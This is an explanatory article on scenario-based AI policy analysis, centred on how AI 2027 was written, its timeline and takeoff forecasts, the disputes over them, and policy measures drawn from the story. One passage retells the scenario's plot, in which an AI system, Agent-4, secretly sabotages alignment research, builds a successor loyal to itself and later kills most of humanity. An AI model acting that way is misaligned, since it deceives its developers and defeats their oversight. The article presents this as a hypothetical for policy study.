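# Scenario-based AI policy analysis: how narratives such as AI 2027 are used to motivate and test governance proposals

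## What a policy scenario is and where the practice comes from

Scenario-based policy analysis uses stories about the future to develop and test policies. The analyst writes a concrete account of what might happen, with actors, dates and decisions, then adds a policy and works out what happens next. Armed forces, oil companies and climate researchers have used scenarios for decades. Researchers studying AI adopted them more recently, mostly to ask what governments and AI companies should do if AI systems match or exceed people at most kinds of work.

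Turning a policy proposal into a story with dates can reveal delays that are easy to miss in the proposal itself. For example, one proposal might have governments expand unemployment insurance and retraining once people start losing their jobs to AI, which avoids spending money on a crisis that never comes. In an invented scenario, companies begin to lay off bookkeepers and customer-service staff in spring 2028, and the losses show up in official statistics that autumn. Legislators argue over a bill through 2029 and pass it in 2030. The new benefit and the training places open in 2031, so a bookkeeper who lost her job in 2028 has waited three years for help.

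The proposal's wording did not draw attention to this delay. Once it is noticed, legislators could fix it by passing the law now and having the benefit start when unemployment passes a set level. An observable event fixed in advance for this purpose is called a trigger. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reach much the same conclusion by ordinary argument in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND. They write that governments can wait for observed job losses before activating support, but that budget room, training capacity and portable benefits take years of legislative and administrative work. The story shows what the policy would do if the layoffs happened, but it is not evidence that they will happen, in 2028 or ever.

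Some researchers treat this exercise as a test that a proposal should pass. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls it scenario scrutiny. It involves trying to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better, and noticing where the story becomes hard to write. According to the group's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, many proposals for handling advanced AI fail this test.

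### Scenarios, forecasts, plans and timelines

A scenario is a concrete account of one way the future could unfold. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked 119 people in the European Union, including news readers, content creators and technology developers, to write scenarios about how generative AI could harm the news environment within five years. Each story was about 300 words long and needed a setting, characters with motives, and a plot that led to some impact. The researchers asked for plausible stories rather than predictions, because they consider prediction impossible in this field, though some scenario writers disagree.

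A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and a careful one includes a probability and a date. A plan is a set of actions someone intends to take. In the example above, "one bookkeeper in ten will lose her job by the end of 2028" would be a forecast, the bill is a plan, and the whole chain of events from the first layoffs to the first training course is a scenario.

Writers on AI use the word "timeline" for a forecast of when a given capability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), will arrive. Sarma and colleagues take AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields. Others set the bar at matching the best human professionals in virtually all cognitive tasks, or at automating nearly all of AI research, and the forecast date depends heavily on which definition is used. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers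 that the RAND review cites, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines.

Two people can appear to disagree when they are talking about different things. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 may mean the first such system in a laboratory, while an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 is talking about the whole economy. Both could be right. The same confusion affects policy recommendations. In 2024, RAND ran wargames, a form of tabletop exercise in which people play governments and other actors as a situation develops. Participants' recommendations varied widely depending on how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

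Three more terms come up constantly. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. In theory, AI automates part of the research, which speeds it up and produces better systems that can automate more of it. The RAND review describes a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which even partial automation has this effect. Under a wide range of assumptions, AI in the model goes from slightly speeding up research to being able to replace the researchers in a few years instead of decades. The result depends heavily on how fast and how far AI can automate research tasks, which nobody knows, and no independent team has systematically replicated the model. Scenario writers still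 can hardly avoid making assumptions about the speed and extent of automation, because these determine how many months the governments in the story have to act.

### What will happen, what can happen, how to reach a target

Scenarios are written to answer different questions, and readers who mistake the question will misjudge the scenario. Lena Börjeson and colleagues, in *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), sort scenarios by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, explorative ones what can happen, and normative ones how to reach a specific target. FoAM's *scenario methods*, a practitioners' guide, lists two types in each group: forecasts and what-ifs are predictive, external and strategic scenarios are explorative, and preserving and transforming scenarios are normative. The explorative types matter most for policy. An external scenario describes conditions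 outside the user's control, while a strategic one includes the user's own actions.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a forecast scenario, meaning one offered as a prediction. They call it their "best guess" at what the impact of superhuman AI might look like, in a summary reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The British government's scenarios are explorative. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published five of them in June 2026. *AI Scenarios 2030* states in its foreword that they "are not predictions". A scenario set is a group of deliberately different futures used together. Officials can use one to stress-test a policy, that is, to check whether it still works when circumstances differ from those it was designed for. A policy is robust if it does acceptably well in many of the futures, even if, in each future, some other policy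 would do better.

In a prescriptive, or normative, scenario, governments adopt a recommended policy and the writers predict its effects. One example is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents its plan as what should happen and as plausible enough to aim for. The news site Semafor summarized the proposal as American and Chinese cooperation on a temporary pause in frontier AI research.

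Börjeson and colleagues acknowledge that the types mix in practice. *AI 2040*, for example, contains a plan but also forecasts that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments. The forecast and the plan need separate evidence, since someone can reject the date and still like the plan, or accept the date and think the plan hopeless. An explorative set of scenarios can be faulted for leaving out a future that matters, but a wrong date does it little damage because nobody claims that any one of its futures will come true.

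### From nuclear strategy to a blog post

Accounts of the method usually begin with Herman Kahn, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the 1950s. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so strategists had no past cases to study and had to reason through sequences of moves. Kahn later applied the approach to society at large in *The Year 2000*, written with Anthony Wiener and subtitled "A Framework for Speculation on the Next Thirty-Three Years". Kahn and Wiener used the word "scenario" more strictly than most people do now. Börjeson and colleagues note that the two would have refused to call a prediction a scenario, even one with its assumptions varied to see how the result changes. Börjeson and colleagues use the broader sense only because many practitioners do. Under Kahn's usage, *AI 2027* would presumably count as a forecast rather than a scenario.

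War planners similarly pick a contingency and prepare a response to it, whether or not it is likely. Planners at the oil company Shell brought scenarios into business in the early 1970s, and Shell still publishes them. Its 2025 energy security scenarios combine a quantitative model of the energy system with narratives about geopolitics and supply chains. Climate researchers use the Shared Socio-economic Pathways, associated with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which pair global storylines with modelled social and economic baselines.

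AI scenario work draws directly on these older traditions. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. In describing its method, the centre lists as models Shell's scenarios, the climate pathways and a RAND study that ties new technologies to military contingencies. It chose its technique for combining factors partly because Norway had used the same one in security planning. The remaining model on its list is a single story about AI that one person posted online in 2021.

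Kokotajlo (2021) posted *What 2026 looks like* on 6 August 2021, when he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He wrote a history of 2022, then took it as given and wrote a history of 2023, and continued year by year. He argued that most writers choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events run from past to future and are not arranged to prove a point. He also thought that serious discussion of AI was too abstract, focusing on growth rates and types of takeoff. The researcher Paul Christiano had written stories of AI disaster that people found helpful, but the stories had almost no dates or numbers in them.

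Kokotajlo found the detail the hardest part. He had to keep asking what would really happen next, which made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". In places he settled for a development that seemed implausible because he could think of nothing better. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly, and asked anyone who later criticized him for this to show an equally detailed story they had written in 2021 that had proved more accurate.

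Policy is mostly background in the post, and nobody in the story tests a governance proposal. By 2024 the United States and China are using export controls and tariffs to fight over chips, and by 2026 various countries have patchy, badly enforced rules against AI propaganda.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, reviewed Kokotajlo's post in *Introducing AI 2027* and judged nearly all of it right. He listed three exceptions: America restricted chip exports in late 2022 rather than 2024, AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda did not arrive. Alexander was hardly a neutral judge, and he graded loosely. The post also has Kamala Harris winning the 2024 election. Still, its correct predictions were impressive enough to give AI stories with specific dates a credibility they had lacked. Two of the misses, the export controls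 and the election, concern politics. One post is weak evidence for a pattern, but a policy scenario has to get politics roughly right as well as technology.

### Why AI policy took scenarios up

The case for scenarios in AI policy resembles Kahn's. AGI has no precedent, and planners have no rule for choosing between the closest historical analogies, which suggest different speeds of change. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector lagged the first adoption by two to four decades. A similar lag for AGI would leave plenty of time to prepare. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and cloud software can spread almost at once.

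AI also changes faster than legislation. Sarma and colleagues point out that four leading laboratories released major models within 25 days in late 2025, each briefly topping capability tests before the next overtook it. The International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review published in January 2025, needed two updates before the year was over. A government that waits to see how AI develops may find that it is too late to act. The Centre for Future Generations cites rapid feedback loops as a reason AI needs better planning tools, but concedes that the same loops make long-range scenarios harder to write.

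Probabilities have not filled this gap because forecasters disagree about them. No forecaster has a track record on AGI, because it has not arrived. One analysis of 95 older predictions found that those of experts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had failed. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. In the survey of AI researchers, the median date for human-level machines moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 editions. A policy designed around one date would need revising each time expert forecasts changed.

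Sarma and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". They compare this to defence planning, where American planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001 even if they think it unlikely, without waiting for agreement on the odds. The planners look for situations that are plausible and consequential and that require preparation, then develop responses. Sarma and colleagues argue that agencies should likewise include an early arrival of AGI in their contingency planning.

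A second argument is that decision-makers have tended to neglect forecasts because a bare probability gives them little to act on. A minister told that an event has a 20 per cent chance still does not know whether any decision of hers would raise or lower it. With a scenario, she can at least ask how the course of events would change if the government did one thing instead of another. The RAND paper therefore calls for combining forecasts with scenarios, with separate estimates for what follows from different choices.

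Planning with scenarios still involves probabilities, because somebody has to judge which futures are likely enough to plan for. The review treats trends in compute and capital investment as fairly robust signals and specific arrival dates as weak ones, so forecasts can still help to select the scenarios. Severity alone can't determine which precautions to take, since almost any precaution seems worthwhile compared with a catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues give real weight to the downsides of preparing too much, including money diverted from present problems, rules that favour large incumbents, and research that never happens and so can't be counted. They recommend prioritising measures that are useful on any timeline, such as building technical expertise in government and the capacity to evaluate AI systems, and being explicit about which other policies depend on an early or a late arrival.

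The comparison with defence planning is looser than it looks, because a planner thinking about Taiwan knows the geography and the forces on each side, while one thinking about AGI has to imagine the technology, its owners and its effects. The result therefore depends much more on who is doing the imagining. Language models did most of the review's drafting, under human direction and with human checks of the facts and citations, which also affects how much authority it has. The review synthesises existing work and offers no new data, so its recommendation depends on the strength of its argument.

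### The main AI scenarios

GO-Science had produced a first set of five futures before the 2026 edition, with titles such as "AI 'Wild West'" and "AI Disappoints". They appear in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024), which is dated January 2024 although the office published it only in 2025. The table lists this report with the other documents, and the last column separates stories whose authors predict or recommend government actions from sets of scenarios that officials use to test their own policies.

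| Document | Date | Author | Type | Policy in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | August 2021 | Kokotajlo | Predictive | In the background: export controls, patchy propaganda rules |
| *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* | January 2024, published 2025 | GO-Science | Explorative, five futures | Officials bring the policies they want to test |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Kokotajlo and four co-authors | Predictive | Yes, as a prediction of what governments do |
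| *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* | July 2025 | Özcan and colleagues | Explorative, five futures | Yes: a binding international AI agreement is one of the factors that vary |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | June 2026 | GO-Science | Explorative, five futures | Officials bring the policies they want to test |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | July 2026 | AI Futures Project | Normative | Yes, as the authors' recommendation |

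## Writing a forecast scenario: how AI 2027 was made

Work on *AI 2027* began more than a year before it came out. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wrote most of a first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland gave this account in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), where he also explained many of the team's choices.

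### One period at a time

The procedure was close to the one Kokotajlo had used alone in 2021. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues explain in *AI 2027* (2025) that they wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. The one they reached was grim, so they also wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises, which took them several attempts.

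The AI 2027 team drew on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises, Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI and comments from more than 100 people. Much of the compute forecast was ready early, and the team copied its numbers into the story. Nobody knew what goals the AI systems would have, so the team listed several hypotheses and used the one it thought most likely. The forecasts of when the main capabilities would arrive came late, when moving the action to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland says these forecasts mostly explained the team's reasoning, though they did influence the gaps between milestones.

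The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's median estimate when the writing started. In 2024 he thought AI systems were already good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies had barely begun to train them on such tasks. On every benchmark he could find, AI systems would also reach the top score by the end of 2027 if the trend continued. An error in the published models therefore doesn't remove the original reason for the date, but the models also don't independently confirm it.

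Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Always choosing the most likely outcome would not achieve this. If something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, the best guess for any given month is that it won't happen, but the chance of at least one such event over 30 months is 60 per cent, so a history without any would be unrealistic. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few, though critics can correctly say that each one is very unlikely.

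AI Futures Project's *About Us* also offers critics $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

### The story

AI 2027 follows two invented companies, the leading American AI developer OpenBrain and its main Chinese rival DeepCent. In late 2025 OpenBrain is building the world's largest data centres and trains Agent-1, a model that is especially good at helping with AI research. By early 2026 the company's algorithms improve 50 per cent faster than they would without AI assistance. China has only about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, so its leaders start to nationalise AI research and concentrate the country's chips on DeepCent.

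Agent-2 follows in January 2027 and triples the pace of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain tells only the government about it. In February Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The American president had just added security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract, but too late to prevent the theft. He retaliates by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage.

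In March OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. A cheaper version goes on sale in July. By August the White House is considering seizing the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors, and the Pentagon is drawing up plans to attack Chinese ones. Officials also discuss an arms control treaty. China is losing the race and would benefit from a treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

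In September, OpenBrain develops Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and the company begins making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Because training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where somebody could check it, Agent-4 has developed goals that differ from the company's. It sabotages some of the research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. OpenBrain's researchers notice warning signs, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. After someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep going.

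In the "race" ending, Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, and companies and governments hand over more and more work because the systems are so capable. During 2028, robots build factories that build more robots. The United States and China agree to move their AI systems to new chips that will run only a jointly approved AI. The agreement looks like a diplomatic success, but the systems on both sides are misaligned. In 2030, the AI uses a biological weapon to kill almost everyone.

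In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes to pause, and OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI. Its lead of only a few months is too short to be sure that the new systems are aligned, but they turn out to be. A similar deal with China follows, except that the American AI is now on the humans' side.

Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the race ending more likely, but they recommend neither ending. They write that *AI 2027* is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy, though readers could easily take the slowdown ending for a policy proposal because humanity survives in it. Lifland says the team tried for a while to write a version that would still end well if solving alignment took more than two or three months, but couldn't come up with realistic geopolitics for it. The published slowdown ending depends on a gamble that happens to succeed.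 Lifland says they also included it to show where the paths to success and failure diverge, and to avoid seeming more certain of doom than they were.

### Dating the coding milestone

Most of the story's later events depend on Agent-3 arriving in March 2027. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would build such a system, which they call a superhuman coder. By their definition, the company must be able to use 5 per cent of its compute budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

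The simpler of the forecasters' two methods extends a trend found by METR, which tests AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a given success rate. In March 2025, the model the forecasters started from could do 80 per cent of the tasks that take people 15 minutes. They estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. They then estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic put it at a month and a half, while Lifland put it at ten years, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work.

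A working year is about 2,000 hours, so a ten-year task is 80,000 times as long as a 15-minute one, and getting there takes just over 16 doublings. At 4.5 months each, the doublings take 73 months and end in spring 2031. If the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, they take 37 months and end in spring 2028. With the same starting point and target, the assumed shape of the curve changes the date by three years. Lifland gave each of these shapes a 45 per cent probability and gave the remaining 10 per cent to growth that slows down.

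The argument for accelerating growth is that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month project, while going from one day to two may be a bigger step. METR's data gave this some support, since the doubling time was 7 months for 2019 to 2025 but 3.5 months since 2024, though the recent figure relied on few data points.

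The forecasters then added about four months to allow time for the system to become cheap and fast enough, subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than they release, and shortened the whole period because AI tools would speed up the research. The simulation ran the calculation thousands of times, drawing values for most inputs from a range.

The second method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI systems would match the best humans on it, then added time for skills that real work requires but the benchmark doesn't test, such as handling huge codebases, working without automatic feedback and managing several projects at once. Lifland's middle estimates for these gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress. The project also asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch for independent estimates,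 and their middle estimates add up to about 75 months at the same pace.

This method gave Jurkovic a median of 2027 for the superhuman coder, Lifland 2028 and FutureSearch 2032. After allowing for factors outside the models, they settled on 2028, 2030 and 2033. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, a post explaining FutureSearch's later dates, points out that someone still has to choose an approach, divide the work among a team of agents and put the results back together. It also argues that model-based forecasts tend to miss factors nobody thought to include.

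Both models assume no major war or pandemic and no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies, so policymakers won't learn from them how a proposed slowdown would affect the date.

### From coding to superintelligence

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long it would take to get from AI systems that can do all the coding to superintelligence. They first estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or additional compute, then divided that time by how much they expected AI to speed up the research.

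| Milestone | Research speed-up from AI | Human-only time to next milestone (median) | Model's median date | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
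| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | n/a | April 2028 | December 2027 |

For the first speed-up, the forecasters assume that writing code becomes about 100 times faster. Research as a whole goes only five times faster, because running experiments, discussing the results and deciding what to try next become the bottleneck.

For the first gap, the 15 per cent chance that the coder is already a good enough researcher lowers the median human-only time to about 42 months. If AI made research five times faster throughout, closing the gap would take a little over eight months. In the model, the speed-up rises from 5 to 25 as the gap closes, which cuts the time to about four months. Across all three gaps, the same arithmetic fits nearly 120 years of human research into about ten months.

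The multipliers come largely from judgement, informed by surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical situations. The human-only times are even less certain. For the last gap, the forecasters' 80 per cent interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Their interval for the arrival of superintelligence therefore runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, even assuming the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. In the story, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, four months before the model's median.

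Lifland and Kokotajlo's case for a fast takeoff depends on AI research continuing to reward extra effort. If the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than AI systems' ability to find them, progress stops accelerating. Lifland told AXRP that he was very uncertain about this, but that a fast takeoff seemed very plausible when the team used its best estimates.

AI 2027 states where its story becomes less reliable. It bases the part up to the end of 2026 mostly on existing trends. The team starts its tabletop exercise in April 2027 because they felt that was the last point "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves. So the part of the story that matters most for policy, including the treaty talks and the committee vote, comes after the part they trust most.

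### Why the title says 2027

Many people took the title AI 2027 to mean that Kokotajlo and colleagues expected AGI in 2027. In November 2025 the group added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year when they published. They also wrote that their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later.

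The most likely year and the median year differ because AGI can't arrive in the past but could arrive many decades from now. A forecaster might give it a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, with the remaining 45 per cent spread thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50 per cent. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

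The authors' actual median forecasts for the superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030, and their most likely years were 2027 or 2028. Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031. Kokotajlo's was 2027 when the writing began but had moved to a later year by publication.

*AI 2027* is partly to blame for the confusion. The authors called the scenario their best guess, put a year in the title and explained the difference between the mode and the median in an expandable box, though Alexander's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". A government that read the title as a median would have planned for too early a date, while one that dismissed 2027 because the medians were later would have ignored the year the authors considered most likely.

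### The dispute over the timeline model

The most detailed criticism of the timeline model came in 2025 from a pseudonymous computational physicist who worked through its code. One of his main objections was to the accelerating curve for the length of task AI systems can do. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time, then *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. This total stays below 45 months however large *n* gets, so the curve goes to infinity around the end of 2028, whether AI systems start out able to do 15-minute tasks or one-second tasks. Another reader changed the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035.

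Lifland and Jurkovic answer this in their appendix, where Lifland writes that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of accelerating growth, because the case for acceleration is weaker at short horizons. That is reasonable, but the forecaster must then decide when the acceleration begins, and the data are of little help.

A critic showed how little METR's eleven data points constrain the forecast by fitting two different accelerating curves to them. The curves fitted about equally well, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

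He also found places where the presentation made the model look more data-driven than it was. The write-up fits a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation uses dates that the forecasters chose themselves instead of the fitted curve. Lifland replied that the curve had informed their choice. A graph in the story also did not come from the model. According to the accompanying text, the time horizon starts at 30 minutes and first doubles in 4 months, with each later doubling taking 15 per cent less time than the one before. At that rate, AI systems reach one-year tasks in about 23 months, in early 2027, which matches the story's timeline. With the model's own middle values, it takes more than 33 months. Lifland agreed that the graph did not represent the model.

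*Comments on AI 2027* objects to the second method, arguing that people are bad at guessing which skills a job requires, so new gaps tend to appear once AI systems have crossed the old ones. Someone replied there that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from the real goal, but admitted that people once thought of chess in much the same way.

Lifland checked the physicist's critique for factual errors before it was published. He disagreed with much of its reasoning about method but accepted several corrections. He had already revised the model in May 2025, crediting suggestions from Peter Johnson. The revision moved his median from August 2027 to February 2029 under the first method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 under the second. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research made the largest single difference, 13 months under the first method. The most likely year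 moved less, from 2026 to 2027 under the first method and from 2027 to a near tie between 2027 and 2028 under the second.

In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed a bug in how the original code phased in the research speed-up. In their example, AI makes research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end. Halfway through, the speed-up should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. Correcting this would have made the median about nine months later. They also added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

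On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a replacement model, which forecasts when an automated coder will arrive. This is a system that can take over an AI company's programming work, a somewhat easier milestone than the superhuman coder. The new model also ties progress to effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms and data, so it forecasts slower progress if investment slows. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts how earlier forecasts based on computing power fared. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he revised this to 2040. A 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra had a median of 2050.

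The replacement relies even more heavily on the assumption the critic attacked. Lifland now gives accelerating growth a 90 per cent probability, though with a wide range for how strong it is. He argues that some AI system will eventually beat the best humans at tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite, and steady doubling can never reach infinity. The forecasters were less sure in their original write-up, because METR measures how often a system succeeds, and a system could outperform people and still fail more often as tasks get longer. The physicist rejected the idea of an infinite time horizon altogether, arguing that, taken literally, it would mean a task that a person could finish only if given infinite time.

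Even if Lifland is right that the curve must eventually bend upwards, that doesn't establish when. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him on AXRP, asked why the curve should go to infinity in 2027 rather than, say, 2053. Lifland called this perhaps the biggest limitation of the approach. He had set the curve mainly by judging how much harder some jumps in task length are than others, before looking at what those judgments implied, and had given some weight to how well the curve fitted past data.

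The critics have a strong case that METR's data did not establish 2027, or any other year, as the date for a superhuman coder, but they have not shown that 2027 was an unreasonable guess. The forecast is best read as the judgement of a few well-informed people, with the model helping to make that judgement consistent. FutureSearch's later dates show how much the forecast depends on who makes it.

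### How likely is the whole story?

Even with a perfect timeline model, *AI 2027* would be very unlikely to come true as written. The probability of a story is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance, the chance of all ten is about 35 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is about 11 per cent. *AI 2027* has many more than ten steps, and some have much less than an 80 per cent chance. Lifland recalls giving the specific goals that the AI systems develop a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, and the full story can't be more likely than any one of its steps.

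This arithmetic is easy to misuse, because people tend to estimate each step separately and forget to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI automates coding by 2027, and a 20 per cent chance overall that superintelligence follows within a year of automated coding, whenever that comes. Multiplying these gives a 6 per cent chance of both. But Lifland points out that the two are linked. If AI automates coding quickly, that must have required less compute and fewer new ideas than many people thought, and the later steps probably will too. If the chance that superintelligence follows within a year is 50 per cent in the cases where AI automates coding by 2027, the right answer is 15 per cent.

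The better reply to the objection is that a policy conclusion need not depend on every step. People can want a way to detect wrong goals in an AI system without knowing exactly what goals it would have. AI 2027 uses one set of goals out of many because a story needs something specific, and most of the alternatives would have led the characters into similar trouble.

To find which steps a policy depends on, a reader can go through the story and suppose, one at a time, that each step doesn't happen. If the policy would still be worth having, it doesn't depend on that step. The probabilities of the remaining steps are the ones to multiply. A policy is more valuable if it would also be useful in futures the story leaves out, so it helps to consider those too.

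A rule requiring AI companies to protect their model weights against theft by foreign governments is useful only if a company has a model worth stealing, a government is willing to try, and security is too weak to stop it. If each condition has a 90 per cent chance of being met given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 73 per cent. The rule would still make sense if the theft happened in 2031, if Agent-4 were perfectly loyal, or if the thief were Russia, which also tries to steal Agent-2 in the story but fails.

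A plan to halt AI development for three months after a warning sign depends on more conditions than the security rule does. The AI has to be misaligned in a way that researchers can detect, the evidence has to persuade the people in charge, the company needs a lead of at least three months, and three months have to be enough to fix the problem. At 80 per cent each, the chance of all four is 41 per cent, and 80 per cent seems generous for the last one given how much trouble the authors had with it. The plan might still be worth adopting if its downsides are small, but it needs a different defence from the security rule.

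The check only works if the list of steps is complete, and people who like a policy are likely to leave some out. The security rule, for instance, also depends on a rival being unable to build an equally good model by itself soon. In the story, DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026, so protecting the weights helps OpenBrain stay ahead for longer. If the gap were two weeks, the rule would help much less.

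## Getting from a scenario to policy proposals

*AI 2027* recommends neither of its endings, so readers who want a policy from the story have to derive it themselves. One way is to find a point where events could have gone differently, then ask who could have changed them and what those people would have needed to know. The answers suggest a measure, such as a reporting rule or a new legal power. Analysts can then add the measure to the story and see which events it would change.

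### The secret use of Agent-4

OpenBrain uses Agent-4 only inside the company, where it handles cybersecurity. The public and Congress first hear of Agent-4 when the memo leaks in October 2027, a month after OpenBrain develops the model. In the race ending, the committee then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

In AI 2027, the months before the committee's vote offered better opportunities to intervene than the vote itself, although hardly anyone outside OpenBrain and the White House knew enough then to object. Two changed votes would have reversed the decision, but by that point OpenBrain already depended on the system the committee was judging, and DeepCent was close behind.

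AI 2027 mentions several groups that might have acted. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement covered only external deployment, so the institute saw nothing. Congress issued subpoenas only after the leak. Outside scientists could have examined the evidence, which would have helped because OpenBrain had only about ten human alignment researchers with access. In May, the company sidelined or fired staff who sympathised with AI safety because it feared they would become whistleblowers.

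The outsiders didn't know what the company's best system could do or why its managers thought it was safe. That suggests several measures. Agreements with testing bodies should treat internal use as deployment. Companies should report a major new capability when they first observe it and publish why they think the system is safe. The law should stop companies from punishing staff who raise concerns.

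If OpenBrain had to report each capability as soon as it appeared, the public in AI 2027 would hear about Agent-3 in March instead of July, when the company releases the cheaper version and announces that it has AGI. The public would hear about Agent-4 at most a month earlier, because news of it leaks so soon. The reporting rule's main benefit is that it would give Congress and outside scientists about six months to prepare before Agent-4 exists.

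A whistleblower law that bans punishing people who have reported something would not have protected the staff who lost their jobs in May, because they hadn't reported anything. Legislators could also forbid companies to dismiss people on suspicion that they might report something, but OpenBrain removes these employees through security vetting, and it would be hard to tell such a dismissal from an ordinary security decision.

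The story also gives a reason to doubt that openness is enough. After the leak, 20 per cent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem and foreign leaders demand a pause, but in one ending the committee still votes to continue. The slowdown ending follows from the same leak. Disclosure gives people who want a pause a chance to argue for it, but does not ensure that they succeed.

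### What the AI Futures Project recommended

Two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo made the general argument against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that three to nine months typically pass between the first appearance of a frontier capability and its announcement, and he expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep their system secret for longer. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was trustworthy. If they were wrong, humans could lose control of it, and even if they were right, a tiny group would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

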